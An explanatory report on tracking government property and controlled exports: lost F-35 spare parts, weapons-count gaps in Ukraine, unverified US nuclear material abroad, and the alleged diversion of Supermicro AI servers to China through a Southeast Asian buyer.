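The Defense Department already had a way of tracking government-furnished property (GFP), its term for property it hands to contractors. Officials attach a list of the property to the contract. The contractor then records receipts, transfers and losses in a department database, the GFP Module. The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which supervises contractors for the department, decides who is liable for each loss and whether the contractor has done enough to prevent another.

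Since 2015, officials and contractors had disagreed about whether parts in the pool were government-furnished property. GAO set out their positions in 2023, identifying the companies only as contractor 1 and contractor 2. Contractor 2 is presumably Pratt & Whitney, because DCMA's engine office oversees it, and contractor 1 would then be Lockheed Martin.

| Organisation | Government-furnished? | Reason |
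|---|---|---|
| Joint Program Office | Yes | The prime contractor still has custody and control of the parts |
| Pentagon acquisition and sustainment office | Yes | The contract contains the standard clauses on government property |
| Contractor 2 | Yes | Both of the reasons above |
| DCMA's engine office | Yes | It follows contractor 2's treatment of the parts |
| Contractor 1 | No | Nobody amended the contract to put the parts back on it after the government accepted them |
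| DCMA in Fort Worth | No | The same reason as contractor 1 |

Contractor 2 reported its losses through the GFP Module, and DCMA reviewed them. Contractor 1 did not use the module for the pool. It investigated losses itself, recorded them in offline spreadsheets and reported them to the programme office ad hoc. The office had never set up a procedure for receiving these reports.

The dispute also weakened the department's check on the contractor's property records. DCMA reviews each contractor's system for managing government property at least once every three years. Because the Fort Worth office did not count the pool's parts as government-furnished, it left them out of its reviews of contractor 1. The programme office therefore relied on figures from a system that DCMA had not tested for most of the parts.

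By February 2022 the programme office had issued a directive that categorised the pool's parts as government-furnished property, but an internal directive does not change a contract. According to GAO, the government sent the company an amendment with a list of parts on 10 March 2023, and the company rejected it 13 days later. GAO does not give the company's reason, but accepting the list would have brought the parts into a process that can make a contractor pay for parts it loses.

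### A million lost parts

The programme office had no complete list of losses, so GAO combined lists from contractor 1, a subcontractor and the office, and removed the duplicates. It found that contractor 1 had lost more than a million parts, worth over $85 million, between May 2018 and October 2022. The department's definition of "lost" includes damaged and destroyed parts, so some of these may never have gone missing.

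Press accounts confused how many of these losses the office had reviewed. Air & Space Forces Magazine gave the figure as 60,000 parts, "or less than 2 percent", although 60,000 is about 6 per cent of a million. Breaking Defense's *Over $85M in F-35 parts are unaccounted for, GAO says* correctly described the 60,000 as the losses reported to the office, but also called them less than 2 per cent. GAO's own figures are consistent:

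| | Parts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All losses by contractor 1 | over 1,000,000 | over $85 million |
| Reported to the programme office | about 60,000 | about $19 million |
| Not reported | about 940,000 | over $66 million |
| Reviewed by the office | under 2% of all losses, or roughly 20,000 at most | under 2% of all losses, or roughly $1.7 million at most |

The 2 per cent is a share of all the losses, so the office had reviewed no more than about a third of the parts that the contractor had reported to it, and less than a tenth of their value. With better reporting, the office would have known about the other 940,000 parts, but it already had a backlog of reported losses to review.

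The average lost part was worth about $85, which suggests that most were small items such as fasteners. But the unreported losses also included 34 actuator doors worth over $3.2 million and 14 batteries worth $2.1 million, all from the last quarter of 2019. Those 48 items made up about 8 per cent of the value of all unreported losses, and almost three years later the contractor still had not submitted them for review.

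GAO warned that its total might be too low because the lists were incomplete and the prices left out transport and overhead costs. Department officials said the true quantity and value could be significantly higher. GAO did not collect loss figures for contractor 2 because DCMA was already reviewing those losses, so GAO's findings do not show which company lost more.

### The programme office's reply

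The programme office accepted GAO's recommendations but objected to the impression that it had lost track of the spare parts pool. Its spokesman, Russ Goemaere, told Breaking Defense that the office knew where the "vast majority" of the parts were. He put the error rate at around 1 per cent, compared with a government goal of 5 per cent.

GAO's loss figures do not disprove this, and the office may well have been right about most of the parts. GAO's *F-35 Program*, a November 2026 report with the same main title as the 2023 one, puts the department's stock at about 26 million parts. If the stock was about that size earlier, a million lost parts over four and a half years would be roughly 4 per cent of it, or a little under 1 per cent a year.

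But the office had no independent way to know. Goemaere did not explain how it had calculated the error rate, and he acknowledged that a non-government system managed the records. If the rate came from the contractors' own stock checks, it measured only how closely their books matched their own counts. The office's inventory should have provided outside evidence, but it had not produced a total or a list of locations. Because the pool contains so many cheap parts, the error rate among a few sensitive components could also be much higher than the average.

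Lockheed Martin told Breaking Defense that it managed the inventory "in compliance with contract requirements". That could be true, because the parties disagreed about what the contract required. Breaking Defense's account of GAO's findings attributes the missing reports to this disagreement, not to an attempt to hide losses.

### Poor records and a real diversion

GAO's 2023 findings are evidence of poor records, but they do not show whether anyone diverted a part. GAO noted that the department did not know whether losses were accidental or deliberate.

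The same caution applies to the 2026 report's figure of about 17,000 parts, worth roughly $1.3 billion, that the programme office had not entered in its property system as of March 2026. A GAO spokesperson said these parts might be awaiting repair, under repair or in transit to or from a repair shop (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon under scrutiny over F-35 jet parts worth $1.3B*). The prime contractors typically had separate records of them, though those records might also be wrong. The parts averaged about $76,000 each, much more than the typical loss in the 2023 report.

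In September 2026, it emerged that F-35 parts sent from Australia to the United States for repair had gone to Hong Kong instead. The Pentagon confirmed "a shipment issue" with unserviceable components and said it was trying to retrieve them, according to WHDH's *Missing F-35 fighter jet parts were mistakenly diverted to Hong Kong*. Australia's defence minister said he understood none of the parts were sensitive, but Politico had reported that they included a canopy with radar-resistant technology, according to The Straits Times' *Missing F-35 fighter parts ‘not sensitive’, says Australia minister*.

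Drudge Retort's *How a Missed Email Sent F-35 Parts Through Hong Kong* reposts a press account, based on one anonymous source, of why the parts were misrouted. According to that source, the freight forwarder, DSV, warned handlers that the ITAR barred certain countries from the route. A UPS employee missed the warning, possibly because DSV had sent it through a different computer system, and the parts went through Hong Kong instead of South Korea and Taiwan.

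If this is accurate, the failure differed from the one behind NASA's couplers because the forwarder knew that the parts were controlled and had passed on the restrictions, but the carrier did not follow them. A complete property register would have listed the parts as on their way to the United States, so it would not have stopped the shipment, but it could have helped someone notice that they had not arrived. That may be difficult at present, because parts travelling with commercial carriers can be missing from the inventory records, according to Fakti.bg's *Pentagon Cannot Track $31 Billion Worth of F-35 Parts*.

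### What had changed by 2026

The Defense Department agreed with all four of GAO's 2023 recommendations, which were to put the pool's parts under a contract, clarify the department's property rules, create a process for reporting losses and issue instructions for disposing of unwanted parts. The department had expected to finish them during 2024, but in July 2025 all four were still open and GAO was waiting for an update. In August 2026, GAO also considered its 2019 recommendation for a clear accountability policy only partly addressed, because it was waiting for documents showing that the office had carried out its plans.

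After the company rejected the 2023 amendment, the Defense Department promised to put the property clauses and the list of parts in the next contract. But its inspector general found in December 2025 that the programme office had not enforced the property reporting requirements in its June 2024 contract with Lockheed Martin, according to Military Times' *Lockheed still paid $1.7 billion despite poor readiness rate of F-35s* (2025).

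Loss reporting improved somewhat. In June 2025 the department authorised a one-time bulk process for old losses. By March 2026 the prime contractor had used it to submit about $28 million in losses from 2012 to 2025, and DCMA had held the company liable for about $6 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO*. Even if all $28 million had come from the $66 million that the contractor had not reported by October 2022, about $38 million would remain unreported. The Insider's *Пентагон не знает, что стало с более чем 1 млн деталей* reported that the programme office could not tell whether the losses in the 2023 report were among those submitted later.

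The office now has a newer property system but still fills it with the contractors' data. The system has no direct link to the prime contractors' records, and the contractors send their figures for the pool once a quarter. According to UA.News' *Pentagon cannot track over 17,000 F-35 parts*, the office has no procedure for checking these figures before entering them. In the December 2025 delivery, only 29 per cent of the records had serial numbers, so an inspector could not match most of them to a particular part.

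In November 2026 GAO made four more recommendations, and the department again agreed. One is for procedures to confirm that contractors and bases submit loss reports, and to look for patterns in them. The other three cover guidance and training for the officers responsible for the property, how many of them the programme needs and where they should work, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges DOW to Tighten Oversight of F-35 Parts*.

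The Defense Contract Audit Agency is conducting a full inventory with the programme office and plans to finish in March 2027. The inventory could give the Pentagon its first reliable baseline for checking the contractors' records. But the auditors first have to locate the parts, which are spread across more than 700 sites. UA.News' *US auditors find gaps in accounting for $31B in F-35 parts* reports an interview in which GAO's Asif Khan said that in some cases neither the Pentagon nor the prime contractors know where subcontractors are storing them.

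## Weapons and nuclear material held by partner governments

The Defense Department owned the F-35 parts it could not locate and had contracts with the firms that kept the records. But when the United States gives missiles to Ukraine or sells uranium for a foreign reactor, another government takes custody, and American officials can count the items only as far as that government has agreed and local conditions allow.

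### How the Pentagon counts weapons abroad

The Defense Department uses a programme called Golden Sentry to check on weapons it has transferred to other governments. Most items receive routine checks, but some receive enhanced end-use monitoring because they contain sensitive technology, are easy to divert or could do serious harm if diverted. By June 2023 Ukraine had seven types of item that required enhanced monitoring: Javelin anti-tank missiles and their launch units, Stinger anti-aircraft missiles and their gripstocks (the reusable firing handles), AMRAAM air-to-air missiles, Switchblade attack drones and night vision devices.

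The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) describes how the monitoring should work in peacetime. The American armed service that supplies a weapon sends the serial number to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which enters it in a database as the baseline record. Within 90 days of the weapon's arrival, staff from the Office of Defense Cooperation–Ukraine, the Pentagon's team for this work, find the weapon and check its number. They repeat the check every year, and Ukraine must report any weapon it loses or fires. If nobody records a check on time, the database marks the weapon as delinquent.

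This is the same reconciliation as in the warehouse example, with the baseline as the expected stock. It works only if the sender provides the baseline, because otherwise the people counting don't know what they should find.

### A billion dollars of overdue counts

The procedure broke down in February 2022, as Russia prepared its full-scale invasion. The State Department ordered most embassy staff out of Kyiv on 12 February, and the US European Command suspended the inspections six days later. Billions of dollars in military aid then arrived while American staff could make only a few counts, as the inspector general reported in *The DoD's Accountability of Equipment Provided to Ukraine* (2022).

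By 2 June 2023, Ukraine had received items on the enhanced list worth about $1.699 billion. Counts were overdue for items worth $1.005 billion, or 59 per cent of that total.

The share of items overdue for a count had fallen from 87 per cent on 10 February 2023 to 60 per cent on 2 June and 56 per cent on 12 July, although more weapons kept arriving. The DoD Office of Inspector General credited changes in how the Americans and Ukrainians counted them. From July 2022 the cooperation office had more staff at logistics hubs in a neighbouring country, where they could check weapons before handing them over. From November both sides made wide use of handheld barcode scanners, which replaced handwritten receipts and upload the type and serial number of each item. In December the Pentagon changed its rules for war zones so that a count before delivery satisfied the 90-day requirement, and Ukraine's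 forces could do the counting themselves where American staff could not safely go.

The inspectors sampled 174 items added to the database between October 2022 and early February 2023 and looked up who had counted each one.

| Who counted the item | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American staff, in the neighbouring country before delivery | 47 | 27% |
| American staff, in Ukraine | 15 | 9% |
| Ukrainian forces, in Ukraine | 73 | 42% |
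| Nobody | 39 | 22% |

Somebody had therefore counted 78 per cent of the sample. But a count at a hub outside Ukraine confirms only what the United States handed over, and a Ukrainian count comes from the party whose custody is in question. American staff had seen only 15 of the 174 items inside Ukraine. The fall in the overdue rate was a real improvement in record-keeping, but much less of an improvement in independent evidence about where the weapons were. (A scanner also reads only a label, and smugglers of AI servers have moved labels between machines.)

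A second sample covered 129 launch units and gripstocks that had entered the database before October 2022. These items are durable, so most should still have existed even if the missiles they launched did not. American staff had counted eight, all launch units, and nobody had counted the other 121. The contrast between the two samples shows that the new methods had done little for weapons sent in the first months of the war, but it does not measure the effect of the scanners precisely because the samples contain different mixes of equipment.

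### Records that arrived after the weapons

Much of the trouble was that the agency often had no baseline record of an item when it was transferred. For 144 of the 174 items in the first sample, the agency created the database entry between 4 and 27 days after the transfer to Ukraine. The other 30 had no transfer date. Officials told the inspectors that the cooperation office would usually receive a list of serial numbers and look for the weapons, but it was now counting weapons and sending their serial numbers to the agency. The agency often first learned of an item when somebody scanned it.

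A baseline taken from the first count cannot show losses that happened earlier. If 100 missiles left an American depot and 95 reached the first scanner, the database would list 95, and every later check could match that number. The armed services' shipping records could reveal the missing five, but only if somebody compared them with the database. The Air Force's AMRAAM office told the inspectors that it knew which missiles were in Ukraine, but had never sent the serial numbers because it was unaware of the requirement.

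In February 2023, more than half of the Stinger gripstocks that the United States had given Ukraine were missing from the database. The Army had emailed some of their serial numbers in March 2022, but agency staff overlooked the email and did not enter the numbers until 14 months later, after the inspectors asked for the records. Other serial numbers were on paper receipts that nobody had entered.

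Weapons from allies were harder still to follow. The State Department authorised 14 countries to pass American-made weapons to Ukraine, but did not always tell the officials who kept the database. The first sample included 32 such weapons, and American staff had counted none of them before delivery. Ukrainian forces had counted nine, and seven of those entered Ukraine's inventory only after that count. The inspectors thought that without the count, the database would probably still have listed those seven in the country that donated them.

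The database also miscalculated when the next count was due for 73 of the 174 items. For example, of eight AMRAAMs with the same last inventory date, it scheduled five to be counted again in 364 days and three in 461. As a result, it listed some items as overdue when they were not and omitted others that were. GAO had reported this kind of fault in 2019. The cooperation office eventually built its own tracker because the database was unreliable.

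### What the fighting prevented

American staff returned to Kyiv in 2022 but could travel only to low-risk areas. In February 2023, an official said the aim was to count weapons inside Ukraine about twice a month. Weapons often reached the front within days of arriving, and officials knew of no safe way to count them there. Ukraine's ten scanners stayed at logistics sites.

Ukraine also used up items in combat. It gave the Americans totals of the missiles it had fired, but at first without serial numbers, so the cooperation office could not tell which entries to close, and a fired Stinger could look the same in the database as a stolen one. An official said that the database therefore listed thousands of spent weapons as active and overdue.

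Reports of losses came late. Ukraine's purchase agreements required a written report within 30 days, and a later arrangement shortened this to four days. Five reports between October 2022 and February 2023 covered 44 lost or destroyed night vision devices and arrived an average of about 246 days after the loss. Officials blamed the intensity of the fighting and Ukraine's practice of classifying such losses as secret.

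The acting Under Secretary of Defense for Policy objected to the inspectors' conclusions and argued that perfectly accurate, up-to-date inventories were not practicable in a war, and that the United States could reasonably conclude that Ukraine was meeting its obligations on use, transfer and security. The first point is persuasive for weapons at the front, but it doesn't explain the overlooked email or the many weapons that went through the hubs uncounted because of distance and a shortage of staff. On 12 July 2023, 30 per cent of the items were overdue because nobody had counted them before or after the transfer.

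None of this is evidence that anyone diverted the weapons. The evaluation did not cover diversion, and the inspector general's criminal investigators were pursuing allegations of it separately. The Pentagon said it had no evidence of illicit diversion, according to AFP's *Pentagon inspector points to shortfall in Ukraine weapons tracking* (2024). That is only mildly reassuring, because American staff had inspected few of the weapons in Ukraine.

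Reporting became more regular after the evaluation. From October 2023, Ukraine reported expended weapons about once a quarter, and a new arrangement in November emphasized losses of launch units and gripstocks. It also relaxed the four-day deadline for reporting losses to as soon as practicable, and at least quarterly. In 2024, the inspector general returned to two of the weak points. A *Project Announcement* (2024) opened a follow-up on whether the office had enough capacity at the hubs in Poland to count everything before transfer, and the *Evaluation of the DoD’s Accountability of Lost or Destroyed Defense Articles* (2024) examined whether American officials were obtaining complete loss reports on time.

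### Records of nuclear exports

The United States has sold nuclear material abroad for civilian use for decades, under agreements that still bind the buyer after delivery. In 2011 it had 27 of these agreements. They cover the exported material and any plutonium that forms when a reactor burns American fuel. Separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) raise the most concern because either can be used in a nuclear weapon.

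The official record is the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System, a database that the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission run jointly. It covers exports since 1950 and some later transfers between foreign countries. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) reports that the officials who maintain the database called it an accurate record of what had left the United States but said nobody should use it to estimate what was abroad at the time.

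The database cannot show how much nuclear material a partner government currently holds, partly because reports are missing. Nuclear material, unlike a launch unit, also changes after delivery. A reactor consumes uranium and produces plutonium, so a running total would need an entry for each, and the database does not collect this information from abroad. It also does not show which foreign facility holds the material.

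The recipient could supply these details. The United States compares its figures with those of five partners each year, and both sides correct their records where necessary. But only one of the five exchanges information about individual facilities. According to a 2010 Energy Department presentation, the yearly report for Japan ran to 69 pages, while the one for Euratom, the European Union's nuclear community, ran to one. The Euratom report combined the holdings of 27 countries into a single total, so a shipment from one member to another would not change the total.

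The American agencies made no yearly comparison for the remaining partners. Most of these partners had agreed to report their inventories if asked, but the agencies had not asked systematically, and no law or policy required them to.

### The 1,160 kilograms

In 1992 Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission 90 days to report where the highly enriched uranium exported by the United States was and what had become of it. In January 1993 the commission told Congress that it could not reconcile all the records in that time. GAO later examined the supporting documents and found that the agencies had verified the location of 1,160 kilograms of an estimated 17,500 kilograms abroad, or less than 7 per cent.

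The commission's estimates matched the partners' figures in 22 cases and differed in 6. In another 8 cases, the partner did not reply in time. The 22 matches covered only a small share of the uranium, which suggests that the largest holdings were among those the commission could not check. The commission had told Congress that a thorough reconciliation might take several more months if Euratom agreed to take part. GAO found no sign that anyone had finished the work in the following 18 years.

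The other 16,340 kilograms were unverified but not necessarily missing. By 2011 the Energy Department had a broad idea of where much of the uranium was. Officials in its programme for removing vulnerable material said that more than 10,000 kilograms were in reactor fuel in Germany, France and Japan, and they considered that fuel adequately protected. They said that about 2,000 more kilograms, mainly in Euratom countries, were either in use or adequately protected. However, programme officials also told GAO that they could not say how much American material remained at a facility unless the programme was due to collect it. A long-serving contractor at the department had tried to combine the various lists into one inventory and found that they could not be reconciled.

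Energy Department officials instead measured success by thefts. They said nobody had stolen American nuclear material from a foreign facility since the 1970s, when two fuel rods of low-enriched uranium disappeared. GAO replied that reported thefts are a poor measure when the accounts of the material are too weak to reveal unreported thefts.

### Why the agencies rejected a full inventory

GAO recommended that the United States establish how much weapon-usable material each partner held and then compare records every year, facility by facility. The Energy Department, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission disagreed, calling the plan impractical and unwarranted.

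Their main argument was that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already counts the material. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear sites to verify that countries have not diverted what they declared. Its inspectors are independent of both the supplier and the holder, while American officials in Ukraine rarely had a count that was independent of both. But the IAEA does not record which material came from America, and it keeps each country's figures confidential unless the parties agree to share them. Its inspections make a secret weapons programme harder to run, but the United States can't use them to find out where its exports are or whether a partner has moved them without permission.

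The agencies also objected to the cost. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that tracking material after export would require changes to the database, more staff and a long diplomatic effort, and that the benefit would be small for plutonium still in spent fuel. It agreed that knowing the inventory of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium was very important. GAO's recommendation mainly concerned those materials, so the two sides disagreed less than their language suggests. GAO added that neither agency had produced a cost analysis and that, according to the database's staff, the database could already hold the extra information.

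Reciprocity is a more serious difficulty. The agreements generally bind both sides equally, so a partner that lists its facilities for Washington can ask for the same in return. GAO cited Australia as a model because it reconciles its accounts with every partner each year and tells its parliament where Australian nuclear material is. But only a few Australian facilities hold American material, while hundreds of American facilities hold Australian material, so facility-by-facility reporting would cost the United States far more than it would cost Australia.

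The State Department argued that stricter terms would send buyers to other suppliers. Australia's experience is some evidence against this, since the country exports about 13 per cent of the world's uranium each year under some of the strictest reporting rules. This evidence may be less relevant to reactors and enriched fuel, where buyers could have other priorities.

A later GAO report noted that the agencies still had not completed an inventory of American plutonium overseas and still considered one impractical and unwarranted. The Energy Department had also not finished deciding which foreign stocks to remove first, including some highly enriched uranium of American origin that officials had only recently identified. *Fed Agencies Fail To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material* (Bradley and Tabirian, September 2015) reported GAO's finding that American teams had not made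 a security visit in more than 20 years to 11 sites that together held over 3,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium of American origin.

### What the supplier may demand and inspect

The United States negotiated much stronger rights over the weapons than over the nuclear material.

| | Weapons in Ukraine | Nuclear material |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the recipient | Regular counts by serial number, plus reports of losses | On request under most agreements; yearly exchanges with five partners |
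| Counts by American staff | On arrival and every year, where safe | No general right; fallback arrangements if IAEA inspections stop |
| Checks on storage security | Part of the agreed monitoring | Only with the partner's permission |
| Transfer to another country | Needs American consent | Needs American consent |

Both sets of agreements forbid the recipient to pass the goods on without permission, but only the weapons agreements give American staff a regular way to check for breaches. Under the nuclear agreements, the United States may demand its material back if a country without nuclear weapons tests one or ends its IAEA safeguards. As of 2011 it had never done so, and this right does not help it detect smaller breaches.

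American teams visited foreign nuclear sites by invitation, and GAO counted 55 visits between 1994 and 2010. Security met the IAEA's guidelines on 27 visits and fell short on 21, and the results of the other 7 were unknown. After 13 of the 21 visits where security fell short, the teams took at least five years to return. The visits examined fences, alarms and guards, so even full access would have left the inventory incomplete.

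GAO wanted future agreements to include a right of access. The State Department replied that no partner had ever refused its teams access to a site they had asked to see. If so, some of the gaps arose because the agencies failed to plan and request visits, and a new legal right would not have filled them. But that record covers only the sites the agencies chose to ask for, and some partners resisted in other ways. One reactor's supervisor rejected a team's findings because he regarded security as a matter of national sovereignty. Bradley and Tabirian reported that by 2015 the Energy Department itself was citing access to key sites as one of the obstacles to its non-proliferation work.

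The United States could get access most easily while the partner was still waiting for a delivery. GAO found two cases since 2000 in which a country applied for highly enriched uranium and an American team then visited the site that would receive it. In Ukraine, too, the best opportunity to count every weapon came at the hubs, before the handover. After delivery, the nuclear agencies relied mostly on the partner's goodwill. The cooperation office in Kyiv had the right to count the weapons, but the fighting often prevented it from doing so.

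Inspection rights are also hard to add later. Energy Department officials told GAO that systematic tracking would require renegotiating the nuclear agreements, which often run for 30 years or more. India accepted limited inspection rights at the start of its relationship with the United States. A document under their 2008 agreement provides for American consultation visits, but only to two plants reprocessing used fuel. GAO cited the document as proof that partners will sometimes agree to such terms, although no other American partner had an equivalent provision for checking security.

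## Nvidia servers and TSMC chips that reached China through intermediaries

Auditors checking on AI servers in Southeast Asia had access to the warehouse, unlike American officials in Ukraine, who often could not reach the weapons they were supposed to count. But prosecutors allege that the machines the auditors found in the warehouse were imitations.

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. Nvidia designs the best-known of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and firms such as Supermicro, in California, build them into servers for data centres. The buyer of a server may use it, resell it or rent out its computing power. Nvidia deals directly with only some of these companies, so it relies on the others to learn where its chips end up.

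### The servers sold to Company-1

On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men linked to Supermicro, which is not itself a defendant. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty, but Liaw denies the charges and Chang has not appeared in court, so the account below is still largely allegation.

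*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes the route to China. Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Neither Supermicro nor the defendants had a licence to send them there.

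Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the purchases, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Because that figure covers only a few weeks, it is a minimum for the two years. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*, the indictment alleges that most of the $2.5 billion worth ended up in China.

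Supermicro sent auditors to check. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had thousands of non-working replicas ready where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases, and that the auditors saw some of them in August 2025. Some of the replicas were later set out in a warehouse for a US Commerce Department inspection. Even an accurate count in August would have come about three months too late to stop the spring shipments, though it could have prevented later ones.

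### What each check could have shown

Buyer screening seems to have worked at first. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, an account of the indictment, describes how Supermicro's compliance team held shipments and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew. The size of the orders was a useful warning because a company can be absent from every government blacklist and still order far more servers than it could use.

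Prosecutors allege that Chang helped to produce false leases showing that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the machines. The compliance team might have exposed these by asking the landlords or the buildings' electricity suppliers, whose records did not come from Company-1. Prosecutors also allege that Liaw and Chang took steps to get the holds lifted. If the people working against Supermicro's compliance team included a board member, the team faced a difficulty similar to that of NASA's export administrators, who had complained of pressure from managers above them.

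End-user papers, in which a buyer declares who will use the goods, could show even less. They cannot show where the goods are, though a false declaration can help prosecutors later. According to the indictment, the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared the false records together, so comparing the documents would have revealed only careless contradictions.

Serial numbers were weaker evidence than they should have been, because the stickers they were printed on could be moved. Supermicro could compare the numbers in the warehouse with its sales records, but if the stickers had been moved, even a perfect match would not have shown where the servers were. Prosecutors allege that before the Commerce inspection, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on the replicas and their boxes.

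A serial number is more useful when it turns up somewhere unexpected, such as in a repair request from a Chinese data centre. *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) quotes an Nvidia spokesperson saying that the company provides no service or support for diverted systems. This policy makes smuggled servers less attractive to buy. It also gives their owners little reason to contact Nvidia, so the company may lose one of its few chances to find out where the servers went.

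Photographs show the object but say little about where it is. KEYT, an American broadcaster, reported the allegation that Sun sent photos and videos of the staged servers to a compliance auditor who was off-site, "enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1. An auditor can make photographs harder to reuse by asking for a picture of a particular shelf, or of the machine beside a note with a newly chosen number, but the picture still can't show whether the machine works.

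A site visit could have answered that question. The replicas did not work, so an inspector who picked a few machines and had them switched on would probably have found one. Boxed servers in a warehouse are harder to test because they need a suitable power supply and cooling. But their being there was itself a reason for suspicion, since a company that spends billions of dollars on AI servers has a strong incentive to use them before newer chips make them less valuable.

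The value of the audits also depended on who conducted them. According to the indictment, Chang worked with Company-1's executives to manage access during audits and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. The auditor therefore needed to be independent of Supermicro's sales staff as well as the customer.

It is not clear that any of these checks exposed the alleged scheme. The U.S. Attorney's Office called the staging before the Commerce inspection "an attempt to pass an inspection" but did not disclose whether it fooled the officer. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and the broker preparing the replicas, but the office did not say in its announcement who controlled the cameras, when investigators obtained the recordings or what first made them suspicious.

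### Why a larger sample would not have helped

The sampling formula from the introduction can show how much the replicas changed. Suppose that a warehouse should hold 1,000 servers and that 200 of them, or a fifth, are in China. If an inspector checks *n* servers at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is about

1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*

where *p* is the share of servers that are missing and *q* is the chance that the inspector notices when checking the place where one should be. An empty shelf is obvious, so *q* is 1. If a replica with the right label is on the shelf and the inspector reads only labels, *q* is 0.

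| What the inspector does | What is in place of the missing servers | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 30 labels | Nothing | 99.9% |
| Reads 30 labels | Replicas with the right labels | 0% |
| Reads all 1,000 labels | Replicas with the right labels | 0% |
| Switches on 10 machines | Replicas that do not work | 89% |

Testing whether ten of the machines work is therefore much better than scanning every label. Reading more labels makes the inspection longer and the report more impressive, but it cannot reveal a missing server.

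The 89 per cent holds only if the inspector chooses the machines and the customer can't bring in working ones from elsewhere. A test that reads an identity from the chip itself would be better still, because nobody could peel that identity off like a label. Remote checks like those proposed in the Chip Security Act start from this idea.

### The case by December 2026

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. He admitted conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The indictment had also accused him of making false statements to the Commerce officer during the December 2025 inspection. A judge will sentence him in September 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.

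Sun's guilty plea makes it much more likely that the prosecutors' account is broadly correct, but it does not establish what Liaw or Chang knew, which a jury would still have to decide. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026), which survives as a forum repost, reports that the start of Liaw's trial was postponed by four months to March 2027 because Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defence.

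Supermicro maintains that the defendants deceived it and broke its rules. Its chief executive told stakeholders in writing that it had cut ties with all three, and its independent directors began a review of the alleged conduct and the wider trade-compliance programme, with help from a law firm and a consultancy. The review found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the scheme, according to the company's account in UA.News' *Supermicro appoints Mark Long as CFO*. That conclusion is limited because it comes from the company's own board and does not cover managers who have left. The subpoena also covers the compliance programme and internal controls, so prosecutors may be examining the same question.

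### What Singapore could not establish alone

Singapore has been investigating other server sales since February 2025. Its Ministry of Home Affairs said in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that the companies under investigation, including the cloud company Megaspeed, had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone to another country, contrary to the companies' declarations.

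The police could not rely on the declarations, so they also asked for records from the countries the servers came from and those where they might have ended up. This is the same method as matching a warehouse's shipments with its customers' receipts. The servers never entered the Singapore market, and Singapore's own records could show only that they had arrived and left for Malaysia.

The police wanted information that Supermicro held, but the ministry complained that the company had provided "limited cooperation" and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI since September 2025 had produced little. According to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*, Supermicro replied that it had engaged with all of Singapore's requests and that Megaspeed had never been its customer. Mint described Supermicro as one of the companies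 under investigation, but the ministry wrote only that the police had sought information relating to it.

The American and Singaporean authorities also knew little about each other's work. BIS carried out a post-shipment verification at Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, with the company's consent and its chief executive, Alice Huang, present. Singapore had been investigating the company for four months, but the ministry says it first learned that day that the Americans were interested in it. If the two governments had compared records earlier, they might have been able to trace the servers from the manufacturer through Singapore to Malaysia.

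In February 2026 the Singapore police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role in Megaspeed, and barred her from returning to the country. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

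The United States put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that American authorities allege the company diverted advanced AI chips to China. Blacklisting does not require a criminal conviction, so a court or further investigation would still have to establish the facts. The blacklisting also does not connect Megaspeed to the New York case, in which prosecutors have not publicly named Company-1.

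### The TSMC chips inside Huawei's processor

Company-1 allegedly hid where finished servers went, but a customer can also deceive a chip factory, or foundry, about who the chips are for. News emerged in October 2024 that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart for analysis, had found a chip made by TSMC inside an Ascend 910B, an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei. American export controls had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei, and TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020.

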